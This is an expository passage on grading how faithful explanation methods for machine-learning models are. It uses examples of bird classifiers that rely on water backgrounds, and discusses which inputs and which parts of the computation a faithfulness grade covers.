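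They suggest grading faithfulness in two ways. The first is by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. The second is by input, since a method might be reliable for some inputs, and a user could then know when to trust it. They leave the exact measures to future work.

Grading would also help with a faulty assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many pass-or-fail tests, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A test based on this assumption rejects any method that gives different explanations for models with the same predictions. On ordinary lake photos, the two bird classifiers make identical predictions for different reasons, so the test would reject a method that correctly explained them differently.

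A grade for an explanation is useful only if readers know which part of the computation it covers. A list of concept contributions can score perfectly as an explanation of how the activations produce the logit, but poorly as an explanation of how the photo does. In the bird models that Raman and colleagues tested, hiding the relevant body part changed a concept's activation barely more than hiding an unrelated part did.

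The grade also depends on which inputs are used to compute it. The water backbone would do very well on average over ordinary photos, because black-winged birds in those photos are nearly always on water. A judge who uses a model's explanation to decide whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend also needs to know how it performs on unusual cases, which an average can hide.
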